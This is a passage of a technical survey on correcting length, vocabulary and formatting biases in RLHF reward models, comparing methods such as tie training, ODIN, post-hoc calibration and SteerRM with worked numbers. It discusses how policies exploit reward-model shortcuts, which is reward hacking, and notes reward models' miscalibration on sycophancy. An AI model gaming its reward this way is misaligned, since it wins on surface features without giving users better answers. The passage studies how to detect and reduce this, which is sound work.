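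The reward model was more useful in training than its accuracy suggests. After PPO, average response length fell from 2,048 to 1,118. The raw win rate against Llama 2 rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, and the length-controlled rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The raw rate is the safer evidence of better answers because it rose even though the responses were much shorter.

*Crome*, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), also uses language models to write counterfactual pairs, but it starts from a causal diagram of the attributes that make an answer good.

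#### When the correction overshoots

Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten responses to repair the reward models whose preferences they had compared with people's. For each of their five features, they looked for training pairs in which neither response showed the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected response to add it, and they kept the chosen response as the preferred one. They fine-tuned the models on these pairs together with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

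Average miscalibration, the rate of disagreement with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average hides large differences:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

Every new pair counts the feature against an answer, so on average the method penalises the feature whether or not the model was biased towards it. The models already favoured structured answers about as much as people did, and sycophantic answers less than people did. Penalising both therefore moved the models away from human preferences. RewardBench scores stayed about the same, so that benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

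The improvement for jargon is the most encouraging vocabulary result in this area, though jargon rewrites change more than vocabulary. Developers who use this method should first measure whether the reward model's scores favour a feature more than people's judgments do, and stop adding pairs when the two match.

### Ties

A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in surface features, with the winner picked at random. Ties train the reward model to ignore those features, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs train it to penalise them.

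Take a reward model with weight $w_q$ on quality and $w_\ell$ on length. If two responses differ by $\Delta_q$ and $\Delta_\ell$, their scores differ by $m = w_q\Delta_q + w_\ell\Delta_\ell$. With either response equally likely to be the winner, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

*WebGPT* used the same loss for its ties. The slope with respect to each weight is

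$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_q} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)\Delta_q, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial w_\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)\Delta_\ell.$$

In a tie $\Delta_q = 0$, so the first slope is zero and the pair doesn't change the quality weight. The score difference is then $w_\ell\Delta_\ell$, which gives the second slope the same sign as $w_\ell$. Training moves against the slope, so the length weight moves toward zero, where the slope is also zero.

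Ordinary pairs keep pushing the other way, so the weight settles somewhere between. In the formula for the weight on length from the theory of tie training, ties change only the average squared length difference, $V_\ell$. If there are $n$ ties for each ordinary pair, with an average squared length difference of $T$, the weight becomes

$$w_\ell = \frac{2\,(V_q m_\ell - C m_q)}{V_q\,(V_\ell + nT) - C^2}.$$

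Suppose the model's measure of quality is half noise, so that $V_q = 2$, with $V_\ell = 1$, $C = 0.5$, $m_q = 0.2$ and $m_\ell = 0.1$. With $T = 1$, the weights are:

| Ties per ordinary pair | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.171 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 0.187 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.021 |

The weight on quality rises because the model has to use quality to make predictions that length used to help with. Since $T$ is a squared difference, one tie with twice the length gap has the same effect as four ties with the original gap.

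Both sources of a spurious weight are in the numerator, which ties do not change. Ties therefore reduce the effect of both sources without eliminating either, a limit that *Style-Debiased DPO* also notes for differences in averages. This works only if the winner of each tie is chosen at random. Under HelpSteer3's instruction to mark the shorter of two equal responses as slightly better, every tie becomes a preference for the shorter response.

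#### Results on constructed features

Moya and colleagues tested ties on their hotel task, in which irrelevant details such as building age go along with a hotel's true value during training. Their ties paired hotels of nearly equal value whose irrelevant details differed as much as possible:

| Test pairs | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training pairs | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Irrelevant details uncorrelated with value | 74.0% | 82.9% |
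| Irrelevant details favour the worse hotel | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The last figure is better than expected, because a model that still gave the irrelevant details some positive weight would do worse when they favoured the worse hotel than when they were uncorrelated with value. The two test sets may differ in difficulty, or the ties may have pushed the weight slightly below zero, which the simple theory doesn't predict.

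Ties also vary in how much they affect training. The slope contains $\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie has no effect if the model already scores its two responses equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore choose the ties with the largest score differences, which requires only scoring each response. They compared this with a more computationally intensive method that estimates each tie's effect on the model's reliance on spurious features. Choosing by score difference did about as well on hotels and better on their emoji task.

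With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on hotel pairs with reversed correlations was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In the emoji task, also with the correlation reversed, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The advantage shrank as the number of selected ties approached the size of the whole pool.

Neither study tested natural differences in length, vocabulary or syntax. Rewriting a response to change one of these may also change its quality, which changing a constructed feature doesn't do.

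Selecting by score difference could make that problem worse. Suppose 500 of 10,000 candidate ties are false, meaning one response is better. If half of the false ties have a large score difference but only 5% of the true ones do, selection picks 250 false ties and 475 true ones. The share of false ties rises from 5% to 34%, and each of them trains the model to ignore a real difference in quality.

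#### Ties from human raters

Some datasets already contain pairs that raters judged equal, so collecting ties would take almost no extra work. But a rater who prefers longer responses may call two responses equal when the longer one is worse, and training on that tie would preserve the bias. In the comments on *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a commenter and one of the authors agree that ties can't improve a model beyond the judgement used to identify them. Ties can still reduce a model's reliance on features that would mislead a hasty judge but not a careful one.

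Natural ties can also be harmful. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translation and summarisation worse. Two variants of DPO that give ties their own probability avoided this decline. One likely reason for the decline is that responses in a natural tie are often equal in overall quality but differ in specific qualities. If one summary is more accurate and the other more complete, training on the tie changes the weights for accuracy and completeness as well as for style. A tie made by editing a single response avoids this problem if the edit doesn't change the content.

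### Writing a tie for vocabulary or syntax

For vocabulary, the synonym swaps suggested for test pairs also work for ties, as in these two invented reviews:

> The film opens slowly. The film then gathers pace, and the film ends well.

> The film opens slowly. The movie then gathers pace, and the picture ends well.

Both have 14 words and the same grammar, but the first has 10 different words and the second has 12. The edit can change the meaning. In a technical answer, changing "function" to "procedure" halfway through could suggest that they are different things, so the writer should leave defined terms alone.

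For syntax, the writer can move a phrase:

> The committee approved the plan after a long debate.

> After a long debate, the committee approved the plan.

The two sentences use the same words, so their length and vocabulary are the same. The average dependency length, excluding the link to the root, is 2.13 in the first sentence and 1.75 in the second, because "debate" is closer to "approved" in the second. A difference this small has little effect in training, so the writer should make such changes throughout a response. Delaying the verb with several clauses would make a larger difference, but readers could reasonably judge the result worse, and the pair would no longer be a tie.

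A language model can make these edits in bulk. Both versions should then be rewrites, as in the double-rewriting test. Otherwise, if the rewriter also corrects spelling mistakes, training on the tie teaches the reward model that spelling mistakes don't matter.

Ties need the same checks as counterfactual test pairs, and the two versions should also differ in the target feature by at least as much as ordinary pairs typically do. People checking the content should be asked whether either version contains a fact, qualification or instruction that the other lacks, and whether either is harder to follow. Asking only which version they prefer isn't enough, because they may prefer the feature itself. If the developer selects ties by score difference, people should check the selected ties, not just a sample of the pool.

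The developer should hold some ties out of training. The average squared score difference on these ties, which Moya and colleagues use to measure spurious reliance, should fall after training. This average would also fall if all the model's scores moved closer together, so the developer should divide it by the average squared score difference on ordinary pairs.

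## Changing the reward model, its scores or the training objective

Developers can also correct for length without changing the preference pairs. They can change how the reward model learns from the pairs, adjust its scores afterwards, or add a correction when they train the language model.

Most of these methods assume that a good score would be unrelated to length. Suppose that quality $q$ and length $\ell$ correlate at 0.5, with both scaled to a variance of 1. The score $q - 0.5\ell$ is then uncorrelated with length, but padding an answer by one standard deviation of length lowers its score as much as losing half a standard deviation of quality. Removing the whole correlation can therefore penalize length, as balancing the data can.

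### Separating length inside the reward model

#### A second model that absorbs length

Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together and kept only one. The main model gives a response $y$ the score $m(y)$, and a "bias-only" model gives it $b(y)$. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the loss for this kind of method as

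$$-\log\sigma\big(m(y_c)+b(y_c)-m(y_r)-b(y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If $b$ already accounts for the longer response's advantage, $m$ gains little by accounting for it again. The developer then discards $b$ and trains the language model on $m$.

This loss has no length term, so the design has to ensure that $b$ captures the effect of length. Shen and colleagues made the bias-only model small (560 million parameters, against 7 billion for the main one), gave it a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input. They assumed that such a model would learn only simple patterns.

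The method reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for one based on LLaMA. After PPO with this method, one language model's average response length was 586, compared with 689 under an ordinary reward model and 513 before training. People preferred the shorter responses 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

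In tests with BLOOMZ, the bias-only model's accuracy rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion. Always choosing the longer response is right for about 58% of pairs in a test set from the same source, so the larger model must have learned something about content as well. Training then does less to push the main model to learn it.

#### Two heads on one model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, replaced the second model with a second output. Two final layers, or heads, read the same internal representation. One produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. The loss is

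$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \lambda_L\big(|\rho(r^Q, L)| - \rho(r^L, L)\big) + \lambda_O\,|W_Q W_L^{\top}|.$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss on the sum of the two scores. The second pushes the quality score's correlation with length $L$ towards zero and the length score's towards one. The third pushes the weights of the two heads, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, towards being orthogonal. Reinforcement learning uses only the quality score, $r^Q$.

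On held-out pairs, the correlation between quality score and length was −0.03, and accuracy was 69.2%, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. The accuracies on each kind of pair are less reassuring:

| | Right when chosen response is longer | Right when rejected response is longer | Scores the longer response higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| *ODIN*'s quality head | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |

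The last column follows from the other two and the share of these pairs in which the raters chose the longer response, which was 66%. The quality head scored the longer response higher in more than 66% of the pairs, although its scores had almost no correlation with length.

A reward model can satisfy a penalty on the correlation between score and length while still favouring the longer response in each pair. As written, the loss computes this correlation across prompts, separately for the chosen and rejected responses in a batch, so it never compares the two responses in a pair. Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the overall level of scores for each prompt, so the model can reduce the correlation by giving lower scores to every response on prompts that draw long answers. Penalising the correlation between within-pair differences in score and length, with the two responses in random order,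 would prevent this.

Another option is to first subtract the prompt's average score from the reward. Wang, Shi and colleagues add a head to predict this average. They designed the method for a different problem, in which a reward model favours one kind of document whatever the prompt requests. For example, when a prompt asked for an advertising phrase, an ordinary reward model ranked a technical article first.

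The language models trained on *ODIN*'s quality score did better than those trained on ordinary scores when the two groups' responses had similar average lengths. GPT-4 judged most of these comparisons, but eight college students also preferred *ODIN*'s responses at each of the three lengths tested.

#### Equal scores across length bins

A correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line relationship. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a stricter condition. They sort responses into bins by length and add a penalty for every pair of bins whose scores have different distributions:

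$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest squared difference between a function's averages under two distributions, taken over a chosen family of functions. If two bins have the same average score but different spreads, a correlation penalty can be zero, while the MMD penalty is positive.

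Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even this condition is necessary but not sufficient for a score to be unaffected by padding. For example, if quality $q$ and length $\ell$ are jointly normal, the score $q - 0.5\ell$ has the same distribution at every length, yet padding a response lowers its score.

A conditional version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. It lets longer responses score higher on average if raters chose them more often, so it requires a weaker assumption about the link between length and quality. In the length experiment, both versions gave better results after PPO than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ moved shorter responses up the ranking.

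The choice of version can greatly affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues applied the method to film reviews in which certain topics were correlated with positive labels. Average accuracy on reviews without the topic rose from 74.4% to 87.9% with the unconditional version but fell to about 61% with the conditional one.

#### A fitted curve

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first train an ordinary reward model and then a small network that sees only a response's length. The small network's output $\hat r$ can be any smooth function of length, and training maximises its correlation with the reward. The reward model then trains on

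$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|,$$

which penalises it for following the fitted curve. The two networks take turns, eight steps each, so the curve keeps up as the reward model changes.

Reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A single penalty per token would therefore be too weak for short responses or too strong for long ones. But the early rise may not be entirely bias, since very short answers often leave something out.

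Zhao and colleagues compared four methods on two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. The second pair of columns below is calculated from their accuracies for each kind of response pair. Raters had chosen the longer response 58% of the time.

| | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, Gemma | Scores longer higher, Qwen | Scores longer higher, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 70.1% | 66.4% | 65% | 69% |
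| Linear length penalty | 70.5% | 67.3% | 63% | 66% |
| *ODIN* | 70.1% | 67.8% | 63% | 63% |
| Fitted curve | 69.8% | 67.3% | 57% | 54% |

The fitted curve is the only method here that reduced the model's preference for longer responses to the raters' own level, with little loss of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues then used each reward model to relabel pairs for DPO. With Qwen, switching from the ordinary model to the fitted curve cut the average response from 254 tokens to 174 and raised the raw win rate from 61.7% to 67.3%.

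#### Factored representations

The method of Yang and colleagues, CausalRM, doesn't need the developer to name a feature. It splits the model's representation of a response into a causal part $z^c$ and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$, and the reward depends only on $z^c$. The loss combines several terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \text{KL}(z^c) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \text{KL}(z^{nc}) - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

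$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss, and the KL terms limit how much information each part can hold. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ requires the two parts together to reproduce the original representation. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an extra head that predicts preferences from the non-causal part, $z^{nc}$. Training adjusts the head to lower this loss and the rest of the model to raise it, which removes information that predicts preferences from $z^{nc}$.

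If length predicts the labels, the adversarial term pushes it out of $z^{nc}$, and the preference loss favours keeping it in $z^c$. The limit on information in $z^c$ counteracts this, but it applies equally to information about quality. The objective has no term that distinguishes length as spurious. *ODIN* supervises its length head for this reason, citing a result that unsupervised methods can't separate factors without further assumptions.

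CausalRM's results are better than one would expect from this argument. Average accuracy on unfamiliar dialogue data rose from 59.7% to 62.3%, and scores on the mathematics problems barely changed with length. Yang and colleagues also added a stock opening phrase to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses. On test pairs where the phrase no longer predicted the label, an ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost only 1.7 points. It isn't clear which part of the method produced these results.

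#### Replacing length with vocabulary or syntax

None of the studies in this section tested lexical diversity or syntactic complexity, but most of the equations could include them. In *ODIN*, MATTR or length-adjusted dependency length would replace $L$, with one extra head for each feature. For MMD, the developer would sort responses into bins by MATTR. Using several features at once is harder, because five bins on each of three features give 125 combinations and 7,750 pairs to compare. The bias-only expert and CausalRM might remove some stylistic preferences without being modified, but the developer can't choose which ones.

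Linear methods don't suit features whose best value is in the middle of their range, as is probably true of sentence length. Suppose a reward model adds $-0.01(s-18)^2$ to the score of a response whose mean sentence length is $s$ words, so that 18 words is ideal. Subtracting 0.1 points per word of mean sentence length moves the ideal to 13 words, but departures from the ideal lower the score by as much as before. *ODIN*'s penalty might have no effect, because sentence length has zero correlation with the score if lengths are spread symmetrically around 18. Fitting a curve or comparing scores across sentence-length bins would detect the pattern.

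Detecting it doesn't make it a bias, however. Readers may have good reasons to dislike both choppy and sprawling sentences.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

#### Subtracting the average at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model unchanged and correct its output. They assume that the score of a response $x$ is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on a measurable feature $c(x)$, here its length in characters:

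$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(c(x)).$$

They estimate the bias by averaging the scores of all responses of similar length, then subtract it. Suppose responses of about 100 words average 1.0 and responses of about 300 words average 1.8. A 300-word answer scores 2.1 and a 100-word answer to the same prompt scores 1.6:

| | Raw score | Average at that length | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300-word answer | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
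| 100-word answer | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The 0.8-point correction turns the longer answer's 0.5-point lead into a 0.3-point deficit. It is right only if 300-word answers are no better on average than 100-word answers. If half of the 0.8-point gap in average scores reflects better content, the correction should be 0.4 points, and the longer answer should still lead by 0.1.

The method also assumes that the bias changes gradually with length and that there are enough responses at every length to average. Huang and colleagues prefer locally weighted regression because it depends less on the width of the averaging window. It fits a short straight line around each length, giving more weight to responses closer to that length, then refits with less weight on outliers. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scores were enough for an improvement.

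Across 33 reward models, calibration cut the average strength of the rank correlation with length from 0.29 to 0.02 and raised the average RewardBench score by 2.93 points. (The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points comes from applying a fixed length penalty first.) But the shorter response is the correct choice in 60% of RewardBench's pairs and in 90% of those in its hardest chat subset, so any method that lowers the scores of long responses will tend to gain on the benchmark. When Huang and colleagues multiplied the correction by a constant, RewardBench scores were highest at 1.4, which penalises length beyond the point of zero correlation.

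Training results are better evidence because they show whether the calibrated scores lead to a better language model. Huang and colleagues used the calibrated scores to label pairs for DPO in four combinations of language model and reward model. Length-controlled win rates were 7 to 10 points higher than for DPO with the original scores, and responses were 326 to 580 characters shorter. A correction at about half strength gave part of the gain, so developers who think longer responses deserve some of their higher scores can use a smaller constant.

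Fixed penalties are less dependable than calibration because reward models use different scales. Huang and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points per character from every model's scores. This helped many models but had no effect on most of those that take their scores from DPO, whose scores are much larger. Calibration estimates the scale from the scores themselves, but its simpler version, which averages within a fixed window, lowered one DPO model's benchmark score from 71.5 to 49.9.

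The average score at each length combines answers to different prompts, so it has the same weakness as *ODIN*'s correlation. If hard questions get long answers and low scores, the curve will understate the bias. For a GPT-4 judge that compares two answers directly, Huang and colleagues instead predicted the difference in scores from the difference in length. This method compares answers to the same prompt and would also work for reward models.

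Calibration is the easiest of these methods to try on vocabulary or syntax, because $c(x)$ can be any number computed from the text and the curve can rise and then fall. Huang and colleagues also applied it to a count of Markdown features, which raised RewardBench scores by 1.86 points. Correcting for Markdown and length together raised them by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. They suggest this is partly because the two features overlap, and TTR would overlap with length too. MATTR is a safer choice, though many short responses would have to go uncorrected.

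#### Suppressing internal features

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) intervenes while the reward model processes a response. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, for example, responds to the asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown.

To find features related to formatting, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain text. For each feature, they calculated the average difference in activity between the two versions and divided it by a measure of how much the difference varied. The ten features with the highest results respond strongly and consistently to Markdown, and the method sets them to zero whenever the reward model scores a response.

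Accuracy on RM-Bench, averaged over six reward models, rose by 7.3 points in the hard setting, where the wrong response is more elaborate. It fell by 5.1 points in the easy setting and by 1.0 point when the styles matched. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the main effect was that the models' errors depended less on formatting.

This result depends on the autoencoder. When Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain text directly from the model's internal activity, overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. It also matters that the features are chosen on the same reward model they are applied to. Features found on one reward model raised another's hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%.

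The method needs an autoencoder already trained for the same base model, and passing the model's activations through it introduces some error even if no feature is removed. Sun and colleagues used only the first ten layers because the error grew sharply in later layers.

In a second test, adding polite phrases to wrong responses lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features restored it to 66.0%. Markdown and politeness both leave recognisable marks at particular points in a text, but lexical diversity and sentence structure depend on relations between words, so they may not correspond to a few features in the early layers. This could be tested on pairs made with the synonym swaps and moved phrases suggested for ties.

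### Correcting the language model's training

#### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward during PPO:

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{L}{N}\right)\sigma,$$

where $L$ is the response's length, $N$ is a length that responses should not exceed, and $\sigma$ is a running estimate of the reward's standard deviation. They also tried leaving out responses above a length limit, rescaling the reward by its running average and spread, and tripling the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each cell gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO, as judged by language models:

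| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72, 44% |
| Long responses left out | 127, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Rescaled reward | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Stronger drift penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |

"Failed" means the reward did not increase during training. Stricter penalties generally made this worse. Singhal and colleagues take the failures as further evidence that PPO depends on length, since a penalty leaves little reward to gain if most of it comes from longer responses. But their own estimates fit this explanation poorly, because length accounted for less of the gain on Stack, where the penalty failed, than on RLCD, where it worked. Some of the failures may come from unstable training.

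*ODIN* points out that Singhal and colleagues' penalty of $\sigma/N$ per token cancels the correlation $\rho$ between reward and length only if $N = \sigma_L/\rho$, where $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of length. For the correlation to cancel, the penalty per token has to equal the covariance of reward and length divided by the variance of length, which is $\rho\sigma/\sigma_L$. Both $\rho$ and $\sigma_L$ change as the language model learns.

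*ODIN* used a constant penalty per token and tuned it by hand. This gave better results at a given length than no penalty, but worse results than training on *ODIN*'s quality score.

A developer could penalise any feature that a program can compute quickly. *SAGA* trained Scandinavian language models on a reward that included MATTR and tree depth as bonuses rather than penalties, so computing such features during reinforcement learning is practical. However, a language model may satisfy a penalty in the easiest way available. Penalising MATTR rewards needless repetition, and penalising dependency length rewards very short sentences. For a feature whose best value is in the middle of its range, penalising distance from a target would work better than a linear penalty, but the developer has to choose the target.

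#### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward to adjust, so the correction has to go into its loss. Park and colleagues added a length term to DPO in 2024, as Zhao and colleagues note. The form of such a term follows from the penalised reward. If a language model maximises $r - \alpha L$ with the usual penalty for drift, the best policy satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \alpha L(y) + \text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

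Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)} + \alpha\,(L_c - L_r)\right).$$

The last term already lowers the loss when the chosen response is longer, so those pairs change the language model less, while pairs with a shorter chosen response change it more. In the earlier dataset, the longer response wins 60 pairs in 100 and the gap in length is always the same. If $\alpha$ times that gap is 0.41, each of the 60 pairs has a weight of 0.4 at the start of training and each of the other 40 has a weight of 0.6. The two groups then balance, because each has a total weight of 24.

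Like a regression, this correction can't separate useful length from padding. It is easy to replace $L$ with MATTR or dependency length, which can be computed once before training because they depend only on the text. Since the term is linear, it also handles a feature poorly when a middle value is best. Replacing $L$ with the distance from a target value would again help.

#### Length-normalised objectives

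DPO can also be sensitive to length because the log ratio in its loss is a sum over tokens, so a longer response contributes more terms. If every token adds 0.02, a 200-token response gets 4 and a 100-token response gets 2. Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.02 for both.

Zhao and colleagues describe two methods of this kind. SamPO normalises the log ratio per token, and SimPO drops the comparison with the starting model and normalises for length. Normalisation addresses an effect of the formula, but a language model can still learn to write more if the chosen responses in the data are longer because raters like length.

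Length normalisation has no equivalent for vocabulary or syntax, because lexical diversity and dependency length don't determine how many terms the sum contains. It may still indirectly change a language model's vocabulary and sentence structure, so a developer should measure both afterwards.

### Choosing a method

Calibration is the sensible first step for an existing reward model. It takes seconds, keeps the original scores and makes corrections of different strengths easy to compare. Retraining makes more sense if the language model will train on the reward for a long time, because a calibration curve fitted to earlier responses may not suit later ones. All of the methods below apply the same rule to every prompt unless the developer adapts them.

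| Method | Data needed | What to retrain | Must the feature be named in advance? | Known side effects and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-only model | Preference pairs | Reward model | No | Leaves some correlation with length, and a large bias-only model also absorbs content |
| *ODIN*'s two heads | Preference pairs | Reward model | Yes | Can still favour the longer response within pairs |
| Equal scores across bins | Preference pairs, with enough responses in each bin | Reward model | Yes | One version lowered accuracy on film reviews |
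| Fitted curve | Preference pairs | Reward model | Yes | May remove deserved credit, especially among short responses |
| CausalRM | Preference pairs | Reward model | No | The developer can't choose what it removes |
| Post-hoc calibration | A few hundred scored responses | Nothing | Yes | Removes credit for useful length at full strength |
| SteerRM | About 500 matched pairs and a trained autoencoder | Nothing | Yes | Lowers accuracy when the better response is also better formatted |
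| Penalty in reinforcement learning | No extra data | Language model | Yes | Can stop the reward from improving, and needs tuning to its scale |
| Length term in DPO | Preference pairs | Language model | Yes | Gives less weight to longer responses that won on content |
| Length-normalised objective | Preference pairs | Language model | Works only for length | Leaves the raters' own preference for length |

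## Telling removed bias from removed quality

Researchers judge most corrections by how much they lower the correlation between score and length. A lower correlation is weak evidence that a correction removed only bias, because longer responses may score higher partly because they are better.

*One Bias After Another* reports a case in which reducing a reward model's length bias raised the correlation between score and length. For each school mathematics question, a language model wrote a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a longer version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is short or long, but several recent models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for length, chose the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was long. The paper's correction narrowed this gap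 by removing the direction in a model's internal activity that separates long correct answers from short ones. For one of these models, it also raised the correlation between score and length on a general benchmark from 0.27 to 0.31, so checking only the correlation would have suggested that the correction had failed.

A falling correlation can also be misleading. *Reward Bias Substitution* applied Huang and colleagues' calibration to five reward models, and the average strength of the correlation across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, the four newer models had negative correlations after calibration, three of them further from zero than before.

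The checks below start with the cheapest.

### Accuracy on both kinds of pair

Suppose the chosen response is longer in 60% of test pairs. A reward model is right on 85% of those and on 52.5% of the rest, which makes 72% overall. The table compares two possible corrections:

| | Right when chosen response is longer | Right when it is shorter | Right overall | Scores the longer response higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
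| Before | 85% | 52.5% | 72% | 70% |
| Correction A | 76% | 66% | 72% | 59% |
| Correction B | 76% | 52.5% | 66.6% | 65% |

Both corrections make the model favour the longer response less often, so both would look like progress if that were the only measure. In every 100 pairs, correction A makes the model judge 5.4 fewer pairs correctly where the longer response won and 5.4 more where the shorter one won. Correction B causes the same loss without improving the model's judgement of pairs where the shorter response won.

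Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to separate a model's ability to tell good from bad from its leaning towards one answer. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two accuracies, and let $z(a)$ be the point on a standard bell curve with a share $a$ of the area below it. Then

$$d' = z(a_1) + z(a_2)$$

measures discrimination. If the score differences follow bell curves of equal spread, subtracting a constant from every longer response's score changes both accuracies but leaves $d'$ the same. In the example, $d'$ is 1.10 before the correction, 1.12 after A and 0.77 after B. Correction A therefore changed the model's leaning and little else, while B damaged its judgement.

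The same calculation helps to interpret the fitted-curve method of Zhao and colleagues:

| | Right when chosen response is longer | Right when it is shorter | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 1.04 |
| Qwen, fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 1.04 |
| Gemma, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 0.81 |
| Gemma, fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 0.92 |

A model that ranked responses by length alone would score 100% in the first column, so Zhao and colleagues argue that the drop there comes from discarding that shortcut, not from a loss of ability. The figures support their argument, since discrimination stayed the same with Qwen and improved with Gemma.

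Overall accuracy can stay the same even when a correction greatly changes a reward model's preferences. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested Huang and colleagues' calibration on RM-Bench, the benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. For the reward model FsfairX, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the wrong answer was more elaborate and fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when the right answer was more elaborate, while overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The correction had turned a strong preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones.

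Shinoda and colleagues' own method takes the neurons in a reward model that correlate most with length and four other surface features, fewer than 2% of the total, and replaces their activity with typical values. They report that it avoids such trade-offs. For the reward model FsfairX, this is partly because the method had so little effect. On another benchmark, accuracy went from 95.1% to 95.3% where the preferred response was longer and from 77.9% to 78.0% where it was shorter.

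Even a correction that leaves $d'$ intact, like A, may have removed something valuable. The labels record only which response won, so they can't show whether padding or useful detail decided the 5.4 lost pairs.

### Padding and detail

Counterfactual pairs can show this if they come in two kinds. One kind compares a plain answer with a padded version of it, and the other compares the plain answer with a version that adds something useful. For the question about autumn leaves, the padded version might restate the point about chlorophyll, and the detailed one might explain why some maples turn red. If the two additions are about equally long, the scores could change like this:

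| | Padded minus plain | Detailed minus plain |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Bias removed | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Over-corrected | −0.3 | 0.0 |

Before the correction, length added 0.4 points and the extra information added 0.3. A good correction removes only the points for length. In the last row, the penalty for length cancels the points for the extra information.

People need to judge both kinds of pair without seeing the scores. They may find that the "padding" makes an answer easier to follow, or that nobody wanted the extra detail. Their verdicts also show when to stop correcting the model, because a correction can overshoot human judgement, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' did for structure and sycophancy.

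### The trained language model

A reward model can pass these tests and still train a worse language model. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can rule this out, even if the evaluator knows every response's true quality.

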